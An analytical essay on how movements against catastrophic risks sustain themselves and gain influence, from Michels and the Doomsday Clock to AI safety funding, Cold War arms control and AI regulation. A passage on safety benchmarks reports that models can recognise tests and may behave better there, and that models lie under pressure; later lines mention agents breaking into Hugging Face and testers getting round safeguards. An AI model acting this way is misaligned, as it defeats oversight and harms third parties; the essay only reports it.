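People who work full time on a danger have a stake in whether it is real. If the alarm was false or the danger has passed, their organisation has no obvious reason to continue and they may lose their jobs. This can lead to goal displacement, in which the organisation's survival replaces its original purpose. Sociologists had noticed this decades before Merton wrote about ritualism.

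### From Michels to Zald and Ash

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of how an organisation's survival replaces its purpose in *Political Parties* (1911). Michels had belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party, which officially wanted to replace capitalism but behaved very cautiously. To compete in elections, the party needed full-time officials, newspapers and money. The officials gained skills that ordinary members lacked, so members came to depend on them and rarely removed them. Many officials had been manual workers and did not want to go back to the factory. A confrontation with the state could also have destroyed what they had built. Michels concluded that the organisation had turned from a means into an end, and that a few officials end up in charge of every large organisation, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy".

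Charities and campaign groups have similar interests. Their staff earn salaries and may have skills that are worth little elsewhere. Donors give because they are worried, so a director who announces that the danger has shrunk will probably raise less money. Experts who have warned the public for years would find it embarrassing to withdraw the warning. A movement can come to overestimate a danger even if everyone in it is honest. If some groups overestimate the danger and others underestimate it, those that overestimate it will attract more money, and after some years most people in the field will work for them.

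The Townsend movement is an extreme case. In the 1930s it campaigned for a pension of $200 a month for every American over 60. After the government introduced Social Security and the economy recovered, most supporters left. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger found in 1955 that the remaining organisation had turned to selling vitamins and holding social events.

In 1966 the sociologist Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, then a graduate student, argued that none of this is inevitable. They agreed that organisations often become more conservative and concentrate on maintaining themselves, but denied that either tendency is an iron law. An organisation also responds to public feeling, to rival organisations, and to its own success or failure. Zald and Ash proposed several conditions that affect the outcome:

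- Stagnation encourages displacement. When a cause still has supporters but makes no progress, leaders find it hard to motivate them with the goal and offer company or material benefits instead.
- Strict membership protects the goal. A group that demands a lot from its members depends less on public opinion, so it is under less pressure to adapt.
- Organisations with a specific goal are more likely to close once they achieve it, whereas those with a broad goal can always find more to do.
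- Radical leaders can reverse the usual drift. If they are more committed than the members, passive members allow them to make the organisation more radical.

In 1973 sociologists compared nine of the article's propositions with the histories of two anti-pornography campaigns and generally found support for them. Two campaigns are a small sample, but the propositions are specific enough to check. Movements that fear a catastrophe usually have broad goals. A group that wants to prevent nuclear war can never announce that it has finished, so it has no obvious point at which to ask whether it should continue.

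### The polio foundation

Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided after a paralysing illness, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American polio foundation, in 1938. The national office decided which research to fund, while local volunteers helped patients and collected small donations in a yearly drive called the March of Dimes. The sociologist David Sills, who studied these volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), thought this division of work helped keep the foundation to its purpose because local branches could not easily drift into other activities.

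The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine and organised a trial of about 1.8 million children in 1954. Its president, Basil O'Connor, committed $9 million to buying the vaccine before anyone knew the results. In April 1955 the researchers announced that the vaccine worked. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

Sills finished the book before the foundation had decided what to do next, but he expected it to find a new purpose, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it later took the name March of Dimes. Sociologists call this goal succession. The foundation had largely achieved its original goal before it chose another, whereas the Townsend movement had drifted into selling vitamins without winning the pension it wanted.

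The foundation may have adopted a new cause partly to save its staff and fundraising operation, but this also preserved a national network of volunteers and a system for choosing medical research, which a new charity would have needed years to build. The March of Dimes was among the groups that later campaigned for adding folic acid to flour, which the United States has required since 1998. The measure prevents serious birth defects in about 1,300 babies a year.

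An organisation continuing after its problem is solved is only weak evidence that it mainly wants to survive. Suppose that 90 per cent of organisations that mainly want to survive continue, and that 60 per cent of the others continue because their skills are still useful. Someone who initially thought the two types equally likely should, after seeing an organisation continue, be only 60 per cent confident that it mainly wants to survive.

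The foundation's behaviour before the success is more informative. O'Connor spent heavily on a vaccine that would make its original purpose obsolete, which is hard to explain if its leaders had cared only about keeping it going. Few organisations that work on global catastrophes will face such a clear choice, because a risk such as nuclear war has no equivalent of a vaccine.

### The Doomsday Clock

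Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine, in Chicago in 1945. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for a catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, without any calculation, because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

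The Bulletin still has no formula for setting the Doomsday Clock. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained that its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, consulted advisers and set the time himself until he died in 1973. A board of experts on nuclear weapons, climate and technology then took over. It now meets with the Bulletin's sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates, before each yearly setting. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, a Bulletin representative said the organisation asks its experts to put nuance aside and judge whether things are getting better or worse.

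The subject has widened a great deal, as a selection of settings shows.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | A North Korean nuclear test, and climate change |
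| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, AI and the rise of autocracy |

The Doomsday Clock is now set closer to midnight than ever before. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blames a failure of leadership, especially in Russia, China and the United States. Its new concerns include "mirror life", artificial cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might spread through ecosystems without normal limits. It also fears that people will use AI to design pathogens, and that armed forces are adopting AI despite the dangers. The next announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

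Michels would have expected the Bulletin to keep the Clock near midnight, and it has had a financial reason to do so. *The Organization Behind the Doomsday Clock* (Associations Now, 2018) cites a 1964 New York Times headline, "Atom Magazine Too Successful". The Bulletin was then in danger of closing, a year after it had moved the Clock back to twelve minutes to midnight.

But the Bulletin later moved the hands back six more times. In 1991 it put them further from midnight than ever before, when the end of the Cold War threatened to make a magazine about nuclear danger seem out of date. That was also the obvious time to adopt new causes, yet its reasons for the next three changes, in 1995, 1998 and 2002, were still about nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. Climate change became a main reason only in 2007. This timing is evidence against the idea that the Bulletin widened its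 subject to survive. Less reassuringly, all eight changes since 2010 have been towards midnight.

Critics question the Clock as a source of information. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that it stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 2007, a much calmer year. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, thinks its "grab bag of threats" may paralyse people. A single number also doesn't show changes that cancel out. If the danger of nuclear war fell and the danger from AI rose, the hands might not move, although governments would have good reason to change their priorities.

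The Clock also has less room to move. The move from three minutes to two in 1953 removed a third of the remaining time, while the move from 89 seconds to 85 removed less than 5 per cent. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert who believes the danger is this great, told 404 Media that so near to midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power" (*The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?*, 2026). In the New Statesman, the journalist James Ball asked what the Clock was for and called it "certainly not empowering".

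Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, defends the Clock by pointing to its reach. She told 404 Media that traffic to the website is up, and doubted that a plain statement by scientists would get the same attention worldwide. Cirincione agrees that no other symbol has come close. This is a good argument that the Clock attracts attention, the second of the four levels of effect, but readers may remember the number and forget the reasons for it. The 2026 statement recommends measures such as new talks between the United States and Russia, but nearly all of them are for governments. The Clock therefore emphasises severity and urgency much more than efficacy, as Benford's disarmament activists did.

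In answers that Middle East Transparent reposted, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that its Doomsday Clock "is not a forecasting tool". This is fair, since the board studies present trends and does not predict a date, but it means that no event can show a setting to be wrong. The board could make the Clock more informative by publishing a separate judgement for each danger and saying in advance what would make it move the hands back.

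### How the AI safety community sustains itself

The AI safety movement has no single organisation like the Bulletin, but it has institutions that keep it going. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe it as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and influence policy on it. A summary by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where several of them worked, lists four sites where the community builds itself and its knowledge:

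- Web forums and career advice introduce people to the ideas and direct them to jobs.
- Forecasts of AI progress give members a shared sense of how much time is left.
- Safety research gives the concerns a technical form. Researchers post much of it on the community's own forums.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that members consider important.

These activities reinforce one another. A student might read an alarming forecast on a forum, get career advice from someone who shares the concern, and write a paper that other members discuss or reward with a prize. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this process to evaluate the community's claims. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes the community more harshly, as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

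Much of this also describes cancer research, which has its own careers, journals and prizes, but these are no reason to doubt that cancer is real. The process is a problem mainly if it prevents people from finding mistakes. A community that only maintained a sense of urgency would also be unlikely to publish forecasts that predict a later catastrophe, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in 2025.

The stronger worry is that people who seem to confirm one another may not be independent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small field in which funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and homes. In November, forecasters shortened their timelines because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. METR has hired people from AI companies and from funding and recruiting groups tied to effective altruism. Its estimate may well be right, but agreement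 between METR and the forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

Some of this insularity has practical causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Most academics also considered the subject fringe for many years, so early researchers had little choice but to talk to each other.

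### Dependence on a few funders

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the study of existential risk depends too much on billionaires and millionaires, who often both fund and advise the field. They think the field has adopted an outlook that suits such people, which they call the techno-utopian approach. On this view, failing to reach the highest possible level of technology is an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lives on sustainably and fairly for a billion years. They doubt that most people would agree. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best, and to give the public a say in which risks are worth taking.

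Cremer described the reaction to an earlier version in a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Democratising Risk*. Some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Other people thanked them privately but did not want to criticise the field under their own names.

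Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for similar criticism. Another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions, and a third wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". One reader blamed the hostile reaction on the paper itself, saying it covered too much and often asserted things without arguing for them. This reader also thought funders should eventually drop people who consistently argue badly. Others answered that this would give funders too much power over which ideas survive.

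The funders' replies are good evidence of what they intended, but they do not remove the problem. Researchers who can get money from only one or two places will be careful about offending even a tolerant donor. A better test would be whether critics receive grants as often as equally qualified people who agree with the funder. Transformer's article is slight evidence in the funders' favour, since it criticises the circle around Coefficient Giving, the magazine's main funder.

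Depending on a few donors is also financially risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a Future Fund, which gave large grants to the field. The fund dissolved the same year, when FTX went bankrupt. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to diversify funding would help with both problems, but only if other funders are interested. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have shown little interest in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

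The field of AI safety is growing quickly but remains small. Stephen McAleese, who tracks its growth, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical research. There are probably more now. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on preparing for advanced AI since January 2024. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

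### Measures that can mislead

Funders like figures such as the number of trainees or papers because nobody can directly measure how much a grant has reduced the risk from AI. An organisation can then start to pursue these figures for their own sake. This is also goal displacement, but it needs no selfish motive, because the staff may believe that more trainees or papers mean less risk.

Suppose a programme trains 100 people. Of these, 40 find no job in the field, 30 would have entered it anyway, and 20 take jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled. The programme has added ten people to the field, although its annual report can accurately say that it trained 100. Some of the ten may take jobs at AI companies, where their work could also make AI more powerful. People who have finished introductory courses also complain that they do not know what to do next. If many of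 them respond by recruiting and teaching others, the field can grow for years without producing much more research.

Counts of papers have a similar weakness, because they do not show whether the results are reliable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for good research practice. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could still be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie scored the papers alone, while proposing a new code of research practice. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result, so the count probably understates how much checking eventually happens. But outside teams can test a claim before publication, and none of the ten papers reported such a test.

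Scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave, seem closer to what matters. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether these scores measure anything beyond general ability. They collected dozens of language models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and combined each model's results into a capability score, using the weighted average that captured most of the differences between models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark.

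The two rankings were very similar for some well-known benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore expect better results on both just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including some for bias and for resistance to users who try to extract harmful answers, did not improve with capability in this way.

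When a benchmark's scores correlate strongly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research is working. The benchmark still has some value, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would not rise with capability either.

In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It records a model's answer under neutral conditions, then pressures the model to answer differently. Larger models had more knowledge but were not more honest. A TruthfulQA score could hide this difference, because more knowledge alone can raise a model's score.

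Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell whether they were in a test or in ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so its score can improve while its ordinary behaviour stays the same. Better-designed questions may not solve this problem.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which has had the safety training. Both copies start with the same general ability, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the training. People who did not develop the training method should run the comparison, using realistic tasks they write after the training has finished. Funders could pay them separately, so their income does not depend on the result.

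## Influence through experts and officials

Research on a danger can lower the risk only if somebody with power over the danger acts on the findings. Governments control nuclear arsenals and can regulate AI companies, so many researchers try to influence officials. A small group can do this without mass support, because a few advisers in the right offices may be enough.

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard account of epistemic communities, groups of experts who share a diagnosis of a problem, standards for judging evidence and a preferred policy. Officials who face a technical question they don't understand turn to these experts for advice, and some members take government jobs. Their proposal may wait for years. When a crisis makes leaders want a solution quickly, experts who already have one have an advantage over anyone starting from scratch. Another political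 scientist, John Kingdon, called such an opening a policy window.

Governments that appear to follow expert advice may instead be following their strategic and economic interests and citing whichever experts agree with them. A treaty alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the scientists and the generals may both have wanted it. Better evidence comes from records of what officials thought before and after they met the experts, and of what they were privately trying to achieve.

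### The atomic scientists and the test ban

As soon as the Second World War ended, American physicists lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress set up a civilian commission instead. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was the main author of a government report proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Few experts have had better access to their government, but the plan also needed Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union rejected it after the American envoy who presented it added penalties that no country could veto. Stalin had in any case already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

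Scientists from both Cold War blocs met to discuss nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957. The conferences gave scientists in each bloc a way to reach the other. Such unofficial talks between citizens of rival states are called Track II diplomacy.

By then the public was worried about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal against testing in 1957, and 11,000 scientists around the world signed it within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

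British Pugwash (2025) gives some of the credit for the treaty to a 1962 meeting where American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of sealed "black boxes" that would record earth tremors unattended. The boxes could have detected underground tests with fewer foreign inspectors, but the treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. The idea may have kept the talks going, but it does not explain the terms the governments agreed on.

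In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work to give a strategic explanation for the test ban. Both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons, and building them would be much harder without atmospheric testing. In return, Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. The Cuban missile crisis had persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that confrontation was not working. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

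McNamara was trying to win over sceptical senators, so his statement is weak evidence of why the government wanted the treaty. The German question is a better guide to its motives, because it helps explain why the two sides agreed in 1963 after years of failure. Fear of fallout, which scientists had done much to spread, explains why governments were discussing a ban at all.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, who has worked on arms control for decades, considers the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty an environmental measure. The treaty protected people from fallout, but testing continued underground (von Hippel 2025, *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*), and both sides could go on developing new warheads.

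### An argument against missile defence

The evidence that experts changed a government's mind is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists argued that these systems would increase the danger. If one side built a defence, the other could overwhelm it by building more warheads, which was cheaper than building the defence. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only the missiles that had survived its attack.

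In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits the idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community. Because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, leaders relied on the experts' theories and models instead of experience. The American government adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union.

The community was unusually well placed to influence policy. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, a set of slides by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023), lists McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow and Henry Kissinger among the participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Between them, the three men served Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon as national security adviser.

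Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is mainly about how the ideas reached Moscow. His earlier paper, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), offers a general explanation. The centralised Soviet system gave campaigners few ways in, but a leader they persuaded could impose the policy. After 1989, when the system opened up, they could campaign more freely but were less likely to see their policies carried out.

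A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checks each step of Evangelista's argument about the treaty and finds strong evidence that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence. By the end of the year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after thought the meetings were the reason. Most of the persuading happened in smaller meetings like these. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, likewise gives much of the credit to a US-Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash and met until 1975.

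The evidence that these scientists persuaded the Soviet government is weaker. They had personal and institutional links to the leadership, and officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967. But there is hardly any record of scientists appealing directly to leaders, which may only reflect Soviet secrecy. The government did use the scientists' reasoning in negotiations, but it could have done so to please the Americans. The leaders were also slow to accept the argument. In June 1967, more than two years after the head of the delegation had accepted it, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected it when McNamara put it to him at a summit in New Jersey.

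One Soviet document does credit Pugwash directly. Evangelista quotes a draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, written in September 1972 and found in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who co-chaired the study group. It lists six agreements as following from Pugwash proposals, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov had inside knowledge of the system, but he was reporting on his own project and had good reason to make it look successful. The report is more useful as evidence of how the influence worked, because it says the participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible.

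Soviet leaders may simply have wanted an agreement with the United States. If their advisers had told them that missile defence didn't work, they had little to lose by giving it up. According to the forum post, this explanation is about as likely as Evangelista's view that many in Moscow still had hopes for the technology. Scientists' warnings would have been crucial only if Evangelista is right. Even then, Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials, as Kosygin had. The post calls the case a "big win" for Track II diplomacy, but its own reasoning implies a somewhat less than even chance that Pugwash was necessary for the Soviet decision.

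### What Nixon's officials wanted

American records are much fuller and favour the strategic explanation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, regarded missile defence as an area where American technology could win. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system with twelve sites. That August the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie. By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites in the near future, so they began to support strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the United States.

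When Congress seemed more willing to pay, the Pentagon changed its position again, and in 1971 it demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The treaty finally allowed two each, but it also permitted research and included a right to withdraw, which Laird's side had wanted. A community can place its members in high office without controlling what they do there. Kissinger had attended the Harvard-MIT seminar, but in a May 1969 memo he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

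These documents show that Adler's account is incomplete, but scientists may still have had influence through Congress, which forced the Pentagon to accept low limits. Von Hippel attributes the opposition to the army's decision to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress then began to listen to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat. Cameron gives more weight to the backlash against the Vietnam War, which had turned many senators against new weapons in general. Both probably mattered, and the Senate was so evenly divided that the absence of either one might have changed the result.

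According to the forum post, the treaty had little direct effect on the danger of war, since neither country had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full-scale attack, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing rapidly. The treaty may have done more good by making later negotiations easier. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped underground nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, but President Reagan refused to join him. American opponents of a test ban had long said that the Soviet Union could cheat. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe from their own experience how scientists responded.

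At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists monitor the nuclear test sites together. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, obtained the Soviet government's approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers usually need, because small explosions stand out more clearly at those frequencies.

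In August the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree until 1992, when Congress passed a moratorium that also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

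Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), the best-known proponents of an economic explanation for Soviet policy in these years, argue that the Soviet economy was falling behind and could no longer bear the cost of competing with the West. This explains well why Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race. It doesn't explain as well why he let American scientists put instruments near a secret test site, when earlier Soviet leaders had refused to admit more than a few inspectors. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev and Cochran's ready proposal explain that decision much better.

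The three authors are describing their own success, but the dates and the signed agreement support their account of the monitoring. Their influence on the end of American testing is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union collapsed between the House vote and the 1992 law, removing the main reason for developing new warheads.

### Who shaped the rules on AI

The evidence on AI policy is mostly bill texts, journalism and companies' own statements, whereas Cold War historians can read declassified government memos. The table's details on New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), those on Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and those on the 2026 federal arrangements from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

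| Measure | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Report the largest training runs and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Voluntary access to models for testing | Operating |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models | These duties began in August 2025; the European Commission later proposed delaying other parts |
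| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Undergo yearly independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
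| US federal framework, June 2026 | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | Operating |

The best evidence of influence through placement concerns President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023) that the research organisation RAND had helped draft it. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, and the provisions it promoted included the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. But much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, which other groups had campaigned on for years. ChatGPT had also drawn wide political attention to AI, and Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

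President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Access to the previous administration had produced rules within months, but the next president could cancel them by signing an order. The government's AI Safety Institute survived, but it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now puts more emphasis on national security.

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". The institute also hired researchers who had worked on safety at the leading AI companies. These appointments are good evidence that the safety movement shaped what the institute does. They are weaker evidence of why Sunak wanted an institute, since he also hoped to make Britain a centre for the AI industry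 and its regulation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed crime and cyberattacks.

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in April 2021, hardly dealt with general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, argued that the law should cover them, and member states were discussing how to do so by late 2021. ChatGPT came out a year later, so it was not the source of the idea, though it probably explains why the final duties were so much stronger. Other interests pushed to weaken or delay the rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect their own AI companies, tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation. In November 2025, when companies had asked for a delay and the technical standards were not ready, the Commission proposed postponing the rules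 for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to sixteen months.

This influence is best documented in California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a well-known statement on extinction risk, was an official sponsor of SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 after strong opposition from technology companies and investors. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, later wrote SB 53, a less strict bill that followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had appointed and left out SB 1047's audits and most of its liability provisions. Safety advocates can take much of the credit for California having a law, but their opponents strongly influenced its contents. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul similarly signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

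The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits, one of the demands that California had dropped. That suggests the idea came from the safety movement, but legislators who voted for audits in 2026 may have been as concerned about hacking as about extinction. In April of that year, Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws.

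Cyber capabilities explain the federal arrangements of 2026 much better than lobbying does. The Trump administration had cancelled Biden's order and opposed state regulation, so the safety movement had little influence over it. It acted within months of the Mythos announcement and used export controls, a tool of national security policy. The movement may still have contributed in the way Kingdon described. Its members had proposed testing models before release years earlier and had helped build the institutes that could do it, so the government had a method ready when it became alarmed. Documents could show whether officials thought the movement had contributed, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration is keeping them secret.

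### Whether developers have changed what they do

The best-documented changes came from voluntary testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of them in response. The companies chose what to publish, but both described specific faults and repairs. These faults concerned misuse and security, not the loss of control over AI that many in the movement fear most.

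The effects of the laws have been less visible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before any law required one, so SB 53 mainly turned an existing practice into a duty, and it leaves the contents largely to the company. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, so the law did not prevent a serious incident, though there might have been more without it.

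OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent for his warnings about extinction risk, helped lead the drafting. Meta refused to sign. The signatories promised to follow the code, but the European Commission had no power to fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

The federal government caused the most drastic change in conduct without passing a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials can delay a release, but a delay of under three weeks makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to find and fix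 a problem.

Under most of these rules, nobody outside the companies can yet check whether developers follow their own frameworks when doing so is expensive. The Illinois audits could provide evidence of this from 2028, if the auditors are independent and see the models companies use internally as well as those they sell.

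## Influence through protest and public opinion

A movement that works through experts can lose its influence when a new government takes office. Protest is the main alternative. Campaigners try to win over the public and hope that politicians who need votes will follow. Campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change have brought millions of people onto the streets, and some AI campaigners want to do the same. But people protest because of opinions they already hold, so researchers must separate the effects of a protest from the effects of those opinions.

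### How rain helps

Places with large protests usually differ from places with small ones before anyone marches. The economist Daniel Hungerman, who studied the first Earth Day, said on an American Economic Association podcast that Boulder, Colorado, probably had a much bigger celebration than Gary, Indiana, but that it would be a mistake to attribute every later difference between the two cities to Earth Day. Comparing the same place before and after a protest has a similar problem, because public opinion may already have been changing, and that change could have caused both the protest and any new policy that followed.

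Researchers cannot assign protests at random, but they can compare places where rain kept people away from a rally with places that stayed dry. If the places were otherwise alike, later differences between them are probably effects of the rally. A study that uses a chance event in this way is a natural experiment.

Researchers estimate the effect of each protester by dividing the effect of rain on the outcome by its effect on protest turnout. Suppose rain reduces attendance in a typical county by 100 people, and a party later gets 1,000 fewer votes there. Each missing protester accounts for ten of those votes. This estimate is correct only if the rain affected votes solely by keeping people at home. If it also cut the speeches short or kept the cameras away, the rally still affected the vote, but ten votes per protester is too high.

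Weather can also affect politics in ways unrelated to protest. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible problems of this kind, many of which could plausibly be large enough to overturn published results.

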